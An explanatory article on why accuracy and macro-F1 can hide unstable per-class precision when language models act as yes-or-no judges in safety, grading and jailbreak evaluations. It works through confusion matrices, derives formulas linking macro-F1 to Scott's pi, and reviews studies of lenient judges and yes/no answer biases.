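# Why accuracy and macro-F1 can hide unstable per-class precision in binary judgments made by language models

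## What do accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1 measure when a language model answers yes or no?

Language models often work as classifiers. A developer gives the model a text and asks for a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a response is harmful or whether an answer is correct. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow instructions in a prompt, while others are trained further (fine-tuned) for this one task. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of judges to their low cost, scalability and strong agreement with human ratings, and note that social scientists now use them too. They also object that safety evaluations often reduce complicated notions of harm to a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". Researchers usually count these verdicts and summarize the counts in a few standard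 scores.

### Uses of a judge

Grading is a common use of yes-or-no answers from language models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the model gpt-oss-120b to grade ten models' free-text answers to clinical questions against some 6,000 criteria written by physicians. The judge received the question, the answer and the criteria, and ruled each criterion met or not met. To check its rulings, three senior physicians ruled on 1,296 of the same points. The judge agreed with their majority vote 94.5% of the time, and its macro-F1 was 0.930.

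Judges also score safety tests. A tester sends a model prompts meant to elicit harmful output, often called jailbreaks, and the judge decides which attempts worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge scores as successful, so any error the judge makes carries over into the published result. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four such judges with the majority label of human annotators on 596 model outputs.

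The third use is filtering content, and a judge that does this is called a guard model. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe one that reads logged conversations between users and AI assistants. It produces 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, rather than a written verdict, and by default flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. Its developers note that missed violations leave harmful content undetected, while false alarms use up reviewers' time. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, has both guard models and general-purpose models make the same choice, flag or do not flag, and warns that accuracy and F1 do not show which of the two errors a model tends to make.

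### One example in four counts

Researchers evaluate a judge by running it on items that already have a reference label, usually from human annotators. They treat the class the judge has to flag, normally "harmful" in safety work, as the positive class.

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 responses, 500 harmful and 500 safe, and mislabels 100 of each. The confusion matrix summarizes the results in four counts.

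| | Judge's verdict: harmful | Judge's verdict: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Truly safe | 100 false positives (FP) | 400 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Truly" here means "according to the reference label", which can itself be wrong. Some verdicts also don't fit into any cell. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), an evaluation of seven guard models on Chinese safety questions, includes models that can also answer "disputed". It scores these models twice, once counting "disputed" as safe and once as unsafe, and leaves out the items whose reference label is "disputed".

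All the usual scores come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | What share of all verdicts is right? |
| Precision of "harmful" | TP / (TP + FP) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | Of the responses labelled harmful, how many are harmful? |
| Precision of "safe" | TN / (TN + FN) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | Of the responses labelled safe, how many are safe? |
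| Recall of "harmful" (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | Of the harmful responses, how many does the judge catch? |
| Recall of "safe" (specificity) | TN / (TN + FP) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | Of the safe responses, how many does the judge let through? |
| F1 of "harmful" | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | How good are precision and recall of "harmful" taken together? |
| F1 of "safe" | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | How good are precision and recall of "safe" taken together? |
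| Macro-F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | 0.80 | How well does the judge do on the two classes, counted equally? |

Every entry is 0.80, but only because the classes are equally large and the errors fall evenly on both. If the 200 errors were split unevenly between the classes, the measures would no longer be equal, and some would move much further from 0.80 than others.

Precision and recall are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. Recall divides it by the number of responses that are actually harmful, which gives the probability that a harmful response is labeled "harmful". Precision divides it by the number of responses labeled "harmful", which gives the probability that such a label is correct. The same arithmetic describes diagnostic tests in medicine. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, points out that sensitivity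 (the medical term for recall) and specificity are of little use to a clinician, who has a test result and wants to know whether the patient has the disease. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems that warn of risky actions, where precision is how often a warning is correct and recall is the fraction of real risks that the system detects. A system can have high precision and still miss most of the risks, or have high recall and still raise many false alarms.

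F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A judge with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. The F1 formula for "harmful" doesn't include true negatives, a point Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) stress in their criticism of the score in *Balanced Accuracy*. A judge can therefore do badly on safe items and still have a high F1 on harmful ones. Macro-F1 also takes the safe class into account by averaging the F1 scores of both classes.

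Macro-F1 is popular largely because accuracy can be high even when a model never identifies the rarer class. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a test in which language models screened papers for a literature review. One model, gemma:7b, rejected all 4,496 papers it classified, including the 172 relevant ones, so its accuracy was 96%. Its macro-F1 was only 0.49, because the F1 for relevant papers was zero. Zhao and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure for a similar reason, because fewer criteria were met than not met. *ClinConsensus* (2026), another medical benchmark with met-or-not-met verdicts, gives the usual justification that both classes contribute equally, so the score is less sensitive to unequal class sizes than raw agreement is.

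The name "macro-F1" is ambiguous, however. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that some researchers average the precisions and the recalls separately, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Scores from the two methods can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from public language-processing competitions and found a formula for the chosen metric in fewer than a quarter. Both medical benchmarks give their formula, which is the average of the two class-wise F1 scores, as in the table above.

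### The two precisions

A binary judge has two precisions, one for each label it can give. Physicians call them positive predictive value and negative predictive value. In machine learning, "precision" alone nearly always refers to the positive class, and people tend to overlook precision for the negative class.

Which class's precision matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A reviewer who reads only the flagged responses relies on the precision of "harmful", which is the share of those responses that are actually harmful. A team that releases every response judged safe relies on the precision of "safe", because one minus that precision is the share of released responses that are harmful.

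Published evaluations are more useful to the reviewer than to the team. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) is typical in defining accuracy for all items but precision, recall and F1 only for the "unsafe" class. Madeyski and colleagues list the metrics in 29 papers on literature screening, where the verdict is "include" or "exclude". Of these, 16 report precision, 7 give the complete confusion matrix and only 4 report negative predictive value, although wrongly excluding a study is the more serious mistake in that field. Content moderation is a different task, and nobody appears to have made the same count for safety judges, but reporting there looks similar. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of speech models with GPT-5.5 as judge, is an exception and gives precision, recall and F1 for each safety class.

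A judge's unreported precision for one class can be very different from its reported precision for the other. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* evaluates four judges, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.174 and an accuracy of 0.621. On 596 outputs, these values are consistent with 47 true positives, 3 false positives, 223 false negatives and 323 true negatives. The precision of "safe" is therefore 323 out of 546, or 0.59. The judge is wrong about four times in ten when it labels an output safe, but is almost always right when it labels one harmful. Calculating the precision of "safe" requires the accuracy as well, because precision, recall and F1 for the positive class don't take true negatives into account.

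Collot and colleagues criticize precision because it becomes negative predictive value when someone swaps the labels and makes "safe" the positive class. This is a fair objection to reporting precision for only one class. It is a weaker objection to reporting it for both, because swapping the labels only exchanges the two values, just as it exchanges sensitivity and specificity. They also object that precision depends on how common the positive class is, which remains a problem when both values are reported.

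### Prevalence and flag rate

Prevalence is the share of items that truly belong to the positive class, (TP + FN) / all items. The flag rate is the share that the judge labels positive, (TP + FP) / all items. Epidemiologists call the flag rate "apparent prevalence", and Opitz calls the corresponding count the classifier's "bias" towards a class.

The flag rate and the prevalence are both 0.50 in the example, even though 200 verdicts are wrong. The flag rate minus the prevalence equals (FP − FN) / all items, so the two are equal whenever there are as many false alarms as misses, however many there are of each. A flag rate close to the true prevalence therefore does not prove that the judge has flagged the right items.

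When the errors do not cancel, the flag rate misstates how common the positive class is. Habibzadeh describes a survey of dogs in Egypt in which 3.8% tested positive for a bacterial infection. The tests detected 28.1% of infected animals, and after adjusting for this, the surveyors estimated the true prevalence at 13.2%. An attack success rate is also a flag rate, so it can be wrong in the same way.

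### What "unstable" can mean

Researchers call precision unstable in at least three situations, which have different causes.

The precision gap is the difference in precision between a judge's two labels on one dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it is about 0.35. The recall gap is the same difference for recall. Such a gap can appear every time someone runs the test, so "instability" here refers only to how far a user can trust one answer compared with the other.

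Precision may also change with the dataset, the wording of the prompt or the judge. On the same 596 outputs, the precision of "harmful" ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across the four judges. The effect of a new dataset is harder to predict, because the new data often have no reference labels. Ovalle and colleagues warn that their guard model's false-positive rate on real traffic may differ from its rate on their benchmark, and they advise users to set the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

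Precision is also subject to sampling error. Its denominator is the number of items that received the label, which may be small even in a large test set. With 500 flagged items and a precision of 0.80, the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 20 flagged items, it is roughly 18 points, and a single changed verdict moves precision by 5 points. Macro-F1 has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.915 to 0.945 for all 1,296 verdicts, but 0.849 to 0.947 for the part of the test that asks whether an answer matched the right evidence. They call the estimates for that part imprecise because few of its criteria were met.

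More labelled data would narrow those intervals, but it would not close a precision gap or keep precision constant on a new dataset. The causes can occur together, usually when the positive class is rare. Collot and colleagues describe the precision of the positive class as "especially unstable" in that case. Rarity lowers this precision because false positives from the large negative class make up a greater share of the "yes" answers. It also leaves few positive cases for estimating how the judge classifies them.

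## Why can accuracy and macro-F1 stay the same while per-class precision changes?

Accuracy and macro-F1 depend mainly on how many errors a judge makes, whereas per-class precision depends on which kind of errors they are. If a judge's misses fall and its false alarms rise by the same number, precision normally falls for "harmful" and rises for "safe". Accuracy stays the same because the total number of errors is unchanged, and macro-F1 may change so little that rounding removes the difference.

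### How the two kinds of error enter the scores

Accuracy equals 1 − (FP + FN) / all items, so it depends only on the total number of errors. It is also an average of the two precisions. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, proves that overall agreement between two raters is a weighted average of scores for the individual categories, and precision is one of the scores to which the proof applies. For a binary judge, this means:

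accuracy = flag rate × precision of "harmful" + (1 − flag rate) × precision of "safe"

One precision can therefore fall while the other rises, with no effect on accuracy.

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for "harmful" and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for "safe". Both formulas also include false positives and false negatives only as a sum. Opitz points out that macro-F1, the average of the two scores, therefore doesn't change with how the errors divide between the two types, as long as TP and TN stay the same.

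Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give an example with 100 items: 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 30 true negatives. Accuracy is 0.70, the F1 of the positive class is 0.727 and macro-F1 is 0.697. Swapping the false negative and false positive counts leaves all three scores unchanged, but the precision of the positive label rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and that of the negative label falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that neither accuracy nor F1 can distinguish a judge that misses positives from one that flags too much. They consider this a serious loss because a judge's strictness or leniency is "often the most actionable diagnosis".

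The two confusion matrices in this example cannot come from the same test set, because the exchange raises the number of truly positive items (TP + FN) from 50 to 60. On a fixed test set, a judge that makes one fewer miss and one more false alarm also gains one true positive and loses one true negative. The F1 of "harmful" then goes up and the F1 of "safe" goes down, so the change in macro-F1 depends on how closely these two changes cancel.

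### A formula for macro-F1

Let e be the error rate, (FP + FN) / all items, and let m be the average of the prevalence and the flag rate. For the even judge in the earlier example, with 100 errors of each type in 1,000 verdicts, e is 0.20 and m is 0.50.

1. The number of harmful items is TP + FN, and the number of flagged items is TP + FP. Together they make 2TP + FP + FN, the denominator of the F1 of "harmful". This denominator is therefore 2m times the number of items.
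2. The numerator, 2TP, is the denominator minus the errors. Dividing gives F1 of "harmful" = 1 − e / (2m).
3. The same reasoning for the other class, with 1 − m in place of m, gives F1 of "safe" = 1 − e / (2(1 − m)).
4. Averaging the two gives **macro-F1 = 1 − e / (4m(1 − m))**.

The split between false positives and false negatives affects this result only through m, the average of the flag rate and the prevalence. When m is near 0.5, even a large change in the flag rate has little effect on macro-F1, because 4m(1 − m) is 1 when m is 0.5 and still 0.96 when m is 0.4 or 0.6. Farther from 0.5, the term shrinks quickly, to 0.36 when m is 0.1 or 0.9.

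Macro-F1 therefore can never be higher than accuracy in a binary task. The two are equal only if m is one half or the judge makes no errors.

The formula connects macro-F1 to Scott's pi, a measure of agreement between two raters that is common in content analysis. Scott's pi compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance:

pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

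*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement measures, describes how to calculate chance agreement for two labels by averaging the two raters' shares for each label, squaring both averages and adding them. If the judge is one rater and the reference labels are the other, the observed agreement is 1 − e and the chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)², or 1 − 2m(1 − m). Substituting both gives pi = 1 − e / (2m(1 − m)), so **macro-F1 = (1 + pi) / 2**. The even judge has a pi of 0.60 and a macro-F1 of 0.80.

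This identity follows from earlier published results. Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, lists an index that Rogot and Goldberg proposed in 1966 for test-retest studies, and it has the same formula as binary macro-F1. Warrens also proves that correcting this index for chance agreement, as Scott defined it, gives Scott's pi. Under that definition, the chance value of macro-F1 is always one half, so Scott's pi equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1.

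The documentation of SuperLim, a collection of Swedish language tests for AI models, is more direct. It describes Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure, as macro-F1 rescaled to run from −1 to 1 on binary tasks. Alpha differs from Scott's pi only by a small correction for sample size. Using the formula in Rao and Callison-Burch, a pi of 0.6000 on 1,000 items corresponds to an alpha of 0.6002.

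Researchers who report Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha next to macro-F1 are therefore reporting one result twice. Warrens (2014) recommends scoring each category separately when agreement differs between categories, because a single overall number cannot fully reflect those differences. With only two labels, however, calculating pi for each class does not help, because both classes always get the same value even when their precisions differ.

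### Three judges with the same accuracy

The effect on macro-F1 can be small, as the earlier example of 500 harmful and 500 safe responses shows. Each of the three judges below makes 200 errors on these 1,000 responses.

| | Over-flagging judge | Even judge | Under-flagging judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 100 | 200 |
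| True negatives | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Flag rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| F1 of "harmful" | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| F1 of "safe" | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.792** | **0.800** | **0.792** |
| **Precision of "harmful"** | **0.714** | **0.800** | **1.000** |
| **Precision of "safe"** | **1.000** | **0.800** | **0.714** |

The over-flagging judge catches every harmful response, but 200 of its 700 flags are false alarms. The under-flagging judge raises no false alarms, but 200 of the 700 responses it labels safe are harmful. A team that releases whatever its judge labels safe would release no harmful responses with the first judge and 200 with the second. Both judges have the same accuracy because each makes 200 errors, and the same macro-F1 because their F1 scores for the two classes are swapped.

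Macro-F1 is only 0.008 lower for these two judges than for the even one. On 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 0.80 is about 0.025 either way, three times that difference, so a reader would reasonably treat the three judges as equally good.

On balanced data with error rate e, macro-F1 can vary by at most e³ / (1 − e²). If all errors are of one type, the flag rate differs from the prevalence by e, so m is e/2 away from one half and 4m(1 − m) equals 1 − e². This gives the lowest possible macro-F1, 1 − e / (1 − e²), while an even split of errors gives the highest, 1 − e. The formula holds for error rates up to 0.5, above which the errors no longer fit into one class.

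| Error rate | Macro-F1, errors split evenly | Macro-F1, all errors of one type | Difference | Lower of the two precisions, all errors of one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9500 | 0.9499 | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.030 | 0.63 |

As the error rate falls, the difference in macro-F1 shrinks much faster than the precision gap because it is roughly proportional to the cube of the error rate. Halving the error rate from 0.20 to 0.10 makes the macro-F1 difference about eight times smaller, but only reduces the largest possible precision gap from 0.29 to 0.17. Macro-F1 is therefore least informative about the direction of errors when the judge is fairly accurate, which is also when people are most likely to rely on the judge.

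When a judge is weak, an uneven split of errors between the two classes can visibly lower macro-F1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the jailbreak judge that missed 223 of 270 harmful outputs, has an accuracy of 0.62 on nearly balanced data, but its macro-F1 works out to only 0.52. If the same number of errors had been split evenly between the classes, its macro-F1 would have been 0.62.

Rounding can hide larger differences in precision. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of exactly 0.80 on the 1,000 responses and a macro-F1 that rounds to 0.80, so the unrounded value could be as low as 0.795. A judge with 178 false positives and 22 false negatives fits these figures and has a precision of 0.73 for "harmful". If the two error counts are swapped, the judge still fits the figures, but its precision is 0.94.

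If accuracy is also rounded, even judges whose errors are all of one type can have the same reported scores. With 196 such errors, accuracy is 0.804 and macro-F1 is 0.796, and both round to 0.80. The precision of "harmful" is 0.72 if the errors are all false positives and 1.00 if they are all false negatives.

### When the positive class is rare

Many safety datasets contain far fewer harmful items than safe ones. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.722 on 1,000 items, and says that "harmful" is the rarer class without giving the number of harmful items. The formula for macro-F1 gives m = 0.10, so the judge had 50 true positives, 850 true negatives and 100 errors. These scores don't determine how many of the errors were false positives and how many were false negatives, so all of the following cases fit them.

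| Truly harmful items | False positives | False negatives | Precision of "harmful" | Precision of "safe" | Recall of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

In the first case, the judge flags every harmful item, but two thirds of its flags are wrong. In the last case, all its flags are right, but it misses two thirds of the harmful items. Anyone deciding whether to use this judge would need to know which case applies.

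Published accuracy and macro-F1 scores can also be consistent with a wide range of per-class precision. The clinical grading judge that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with the physicians on 94.5% of the criteria and had a macro-F1 of 0.930. These figures imply that m, the average of the true and predicted shares of "met" criteria, was about 0.27, but the precision of "met" could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.00. Also reporting how many criteria the physicians considered met would leave only a narrow range.

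Macro-F1 is low when a judge fails to detect the rarer class, as gemma:7b did when it rejected every paper in the literature-screening test. But you can't tell from a low macro-F1 what went wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are harmful. One judge misses 50 of them and raises no false alarms, so its precision for "harmful" is 1.00. Another finds all 100 but also flags 89 safe items, so its precision is 0.53. Both judges have a macro-F1 of 0.82.

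In this case, the two judges do differ in accuracy, at 0.95 for the first and 0.91 for the second. If the second judge had also made only 50 errors, all of them false alarms, its macro-F1 would have been 0.89 instead of 0.82. When the positive class is rare and the number of errors is fixed, macro-F1 is higher when more of the errors are false alarms, because false alarms move m closer to one half.

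Opitz describes macro-F1 as favouring classifiers whose predictions follow the true class distribution. At a fixed error rate, this is true only when the classes are equally large. If the judge made 25 errors of each type, its flag rate would equal the prevalence, but its macro-F1 would be 0.86, lower than the 0.89 for 50 false alarms.

### Recovering the confusion matrix from published scores

Since accuracy and macro-F1 react differently to errors on a rare class, a reader who also knows the class sizes can often work out the four counts. The calculation has five steps:

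1. Subtract accuracy from 1 to get the error rate, e.
2. Solve 4m(1 − m) = e / (1 − macro-F1) for m. There are normally two solutions, equally far above and below one half.
3. Calculate the flag rate, which is 2m minus the prevalence.
4. Multiply the flag rate minus the prevalence by the number of items. This gives FP − FN. Their sum, FP + FN, is e times the number of items, so both counts follow.
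5. Subtract the false negatives from the number of harmful items to get TP, and the false positives from the number of safe items to get TN.

If one of the two solutions gives a negative count, the reader can discard it. Both are possible only if the prevalence is less than e/2 away from one half, where e is the error rate. With an error rate of 0.20, the prevalence must be between 40% and 60%. For a rare class, usually only one solution is possible.

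Collot and colleagues report both the counts and the rounded scores for two judges, so we can test the method on their data. The test set has 1,000 items, 83 of which are violations. Judge A has an accuracy of 0.85 and a macro-F1 of 0.68. These values give about 128 false positives and 22 false negatives, compared with true counts of 133 and 20. The calculated and true precision for violations are both 0.32.

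Allowing for rounding in both scores widens the result only slightly, to between 0.31 and 0.33. For Judge B, the range is 0.40 to 0.44, and the true precision is 0.41. Recall is harder to recover. For Judge A, the range is 0.67 to 0.80, and the true recall is 0.76.

On balanced data the method fails for two reasons. First, the over-flagging and under-flagging judges above are mirror images with the same accuracy, macro-F1 and class sizes, so no calculation based on these figures can tell them apart, even without rounding. Second, macro-F1 barely changes when m is close to one half, so a tiny rounding error in macro-F1 corresponds to a large difference in the flag rate, which makes the counts very uncertain.

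Reporting one more figure that treats the two classes differently, such as the F1 of "harmful", solves both problems. This F1 is 0.83 for the over-flagging judge and 0.75 for the under-flagging one, a difference that disappears when the F1 scores of the two classes are averaged. The formula for a single class, 1 − e / (2m), also has only one solution for m. With an accuracy of exactly 0.80 and an F1 of "harmful" printed as 0.83, the precision of "harmful" must lie between 0.71 and 0.73.

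The method also assumes that the published macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores on one binary confusion matrix. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that an alternative formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, gives higher scores to classifiers whose errors are skewed towards one type. It gives 0.828 for both the over-flagging and under-flagging judges, but 0.800 for the even judge.

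In a binary task, the average of the two F1 scores from a single confusion matrix cannot exceed accuracy. If a paper reports a macro-F1 above accuracy, and rounding cannot explain the difference, the paper used a different calculation. A macro-F1 below accuracy does not show which formula was used, because both formulas can produce one.

"Macro" can also mean an average over something other than the two classes, such as grading criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch note that evaluations with many criteria often calculate a score for each one and then average the scores. Such an average doesn't correspond to a single confusion matrix, so any counts derived by working backwards from it would not be real.

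Recovering the confusion matrix from reported scores is also harder when judges may decline to answer. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 judgments in which both the human and the judge could answer "cannot assess". Excluding every item with such an answer leaves 70 items, 40 of them positive, and gives an accuracy of 0.71. Counting "cannot assess" as negative keeps all 100 items, 45 of them positive, and gives an accuracy of 0.70. A reader who combines the scores from one version with the class sizes from the other will recover the wrong matrix. In their survey of 24 recent papers on language models as judges, they found that authors almost never presented their handling of such answers as a deliberate choice.

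## Why do language models make more errors on one class than on the other?

Language models that make binary judgments rarely split their errors evenly between the two classes. Many approve too often, some favour one answer regardless of the question, and others rely on superficial features such as length in hard cases. How people use the models also matters, because a prompt fixes one trade-off between misses and false alarms, and software may drop or relabel answers it cannot parse. Experiments have demonstrated all five effects, but why the models have their own preferences is mostly conjecture.

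### Leaning towards approval

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged each piece of feedback as "valid" or "invalid". Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". For 1,000 pieces of feedback, rates of 96% and 25% give the following counts.

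| | Judge's verdict: invalid | Judge's verdict: valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly invalid | 19 | 56 | 75 |
| Truly valid | 37 | 888 | 925 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 0.91 and macro-F1 is 0.62. Precision is 0.94 for "valid" but only 0.34 for "invalid", so about two out of three rejections are wrong. A judge that accepted everything would have a slightly higher accuracy, 0.925.

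Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 judges. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. On the same 1,000 items, its accuracy would be 0.82 and its precision for "invalid" 0.21. Its macro-F1 would be 0.60, almost the same as the lenient judge's, although Gemini rejects twice as much invalid feedback.

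Jain and colleagues also tried combining the 14 judges' verdicts. For each of the six models with human labels, they compared the share of its feedback that the judges accepted with the share that the experts accepted. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 points after they repaired many of the unreadable verdicts. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

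The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It could not do much better because the judges tend to miss the same items, and over a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 of them. Choosing four as the number of votes also required human labels, so the veto does not remove the need for them.

Newer models show the same tendency on a different task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers, 43% of which were successful. The models wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected. Part of this imbalance comes from the data. Failed runs were more common, so a judge with equal error rates on both classes would still wrongly accept 1.3 times as many runs as it wrongly rejected. But many judges also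 had very different error rates on the two classes. The two precisions in the table are calculated from the recalls and the class sizes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught | Precision of "success" | Precision of "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Doubao-2.0-Lite | 83.3% | 98.5% | 72.1% | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
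| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Doubao-2.0-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by about one point in accuracy, but the first is lenient and the second somewhat strict.

Other judges are also strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, partly because it marked correct but underspecified answers as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, describes both lenient and strict graders in mathematics. One general-purpose model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, whereas the specialized grader AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% and rejected 39.2%.

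Leniency is therefore common but not universal. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) described a tendency towards leniency, but the judges that agreed best with humans made more errors by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. "Agreeableness" is a name for the pattern of errors, and Jain and colleagues did not test what causes it.

### Preferring "yes" or "no"

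Some models favour one answer even when the question has nothing to do with approval. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short logic questions, such as whether someone who "must" be at a party will "probably" be there. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" from accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes". This recall gap is 1 for a model that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no".

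The gaps ranged from +0.84 to −0.66. They changed direction even within the Qwen3 family: +0.84 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. The smallest model got most of the "yes" questions right and nearly all of the "no" questions wrong, yet its overall accuracy was 55%, close to what guessing would give. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

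The wording of the question also matters. In the study, replacing "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of "yes" answers from 23.5% to 84.5% and lowered its accuracy from 78.5% to 17.5%. The second wording is ambiguous in everyday English and can invite agreement, so the result partly reflects how models interpret such questions. But a developer who wrote a judge's prompt this way would get the same errors.

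*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a bias toward answering "no". Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options, such as "valid" or "void", and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it became "no". The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

Braun's counts fit a tendency to move away from the answer proposed in the question, under both wordings and even when this means saying "yes". They fit this better than Braun's own conclusion, which is that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. If the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a consistent model should say "no" as often as it chose "valid" before. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394, but said "no" to the reversed question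 only 1,390 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. Part of the shift may be a preference for whichever option comes first, because the original questions always listed the same option first.

*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models likewise became more negative without favouring a particular word. They supported statements about values 74.5% of the time when they could answer on a continuous scale, but 60.7% of the time when they had to choose yes or no.

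To separate these effects, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The experiment independently varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last, but almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had no clear preference for either word but a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which remained when the options had neutral labels such as A and B.

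A developer who checks for bias by reversing the question would notice the first problem but miss the second. Reasoning did not reliably solve either, since all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. But moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so Huang's figures measure a preference rather than an error rate.

The researchers varied the form of a question and kept its content the same, so these experiments show that form changes the answer. They don't show how the preference arises. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research on prompts with worked examples, which traced the preference to the most frequent label among the examples, the label of the last examples in the prompt and how common the answer word is in general. The first two explanations cannot apply to a prompt without examples.

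### Relying on surface features

A judge can also favor one class on some items and the other class on others. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu et al., 2025) gave eight models an artificial grammar, a set of rules for combining symbols, and asked whether it could produce a given string. Most models tended to answer "no" for short strings. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini said "yes" more often as strings got longer, and to nearly all strings of 50 symbols. GPT-4.1 answered "no" for most strings of any length.

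GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 had almost the same balanced accuracy, 54.1% and 53.9%, although one model's errors were mostly wrong "yes" answers and the other's were mostly wrong "no" answers. The correct answer depends only on the grammar, so this difference does not come from differing standards, as it might in judgments of harmful content.

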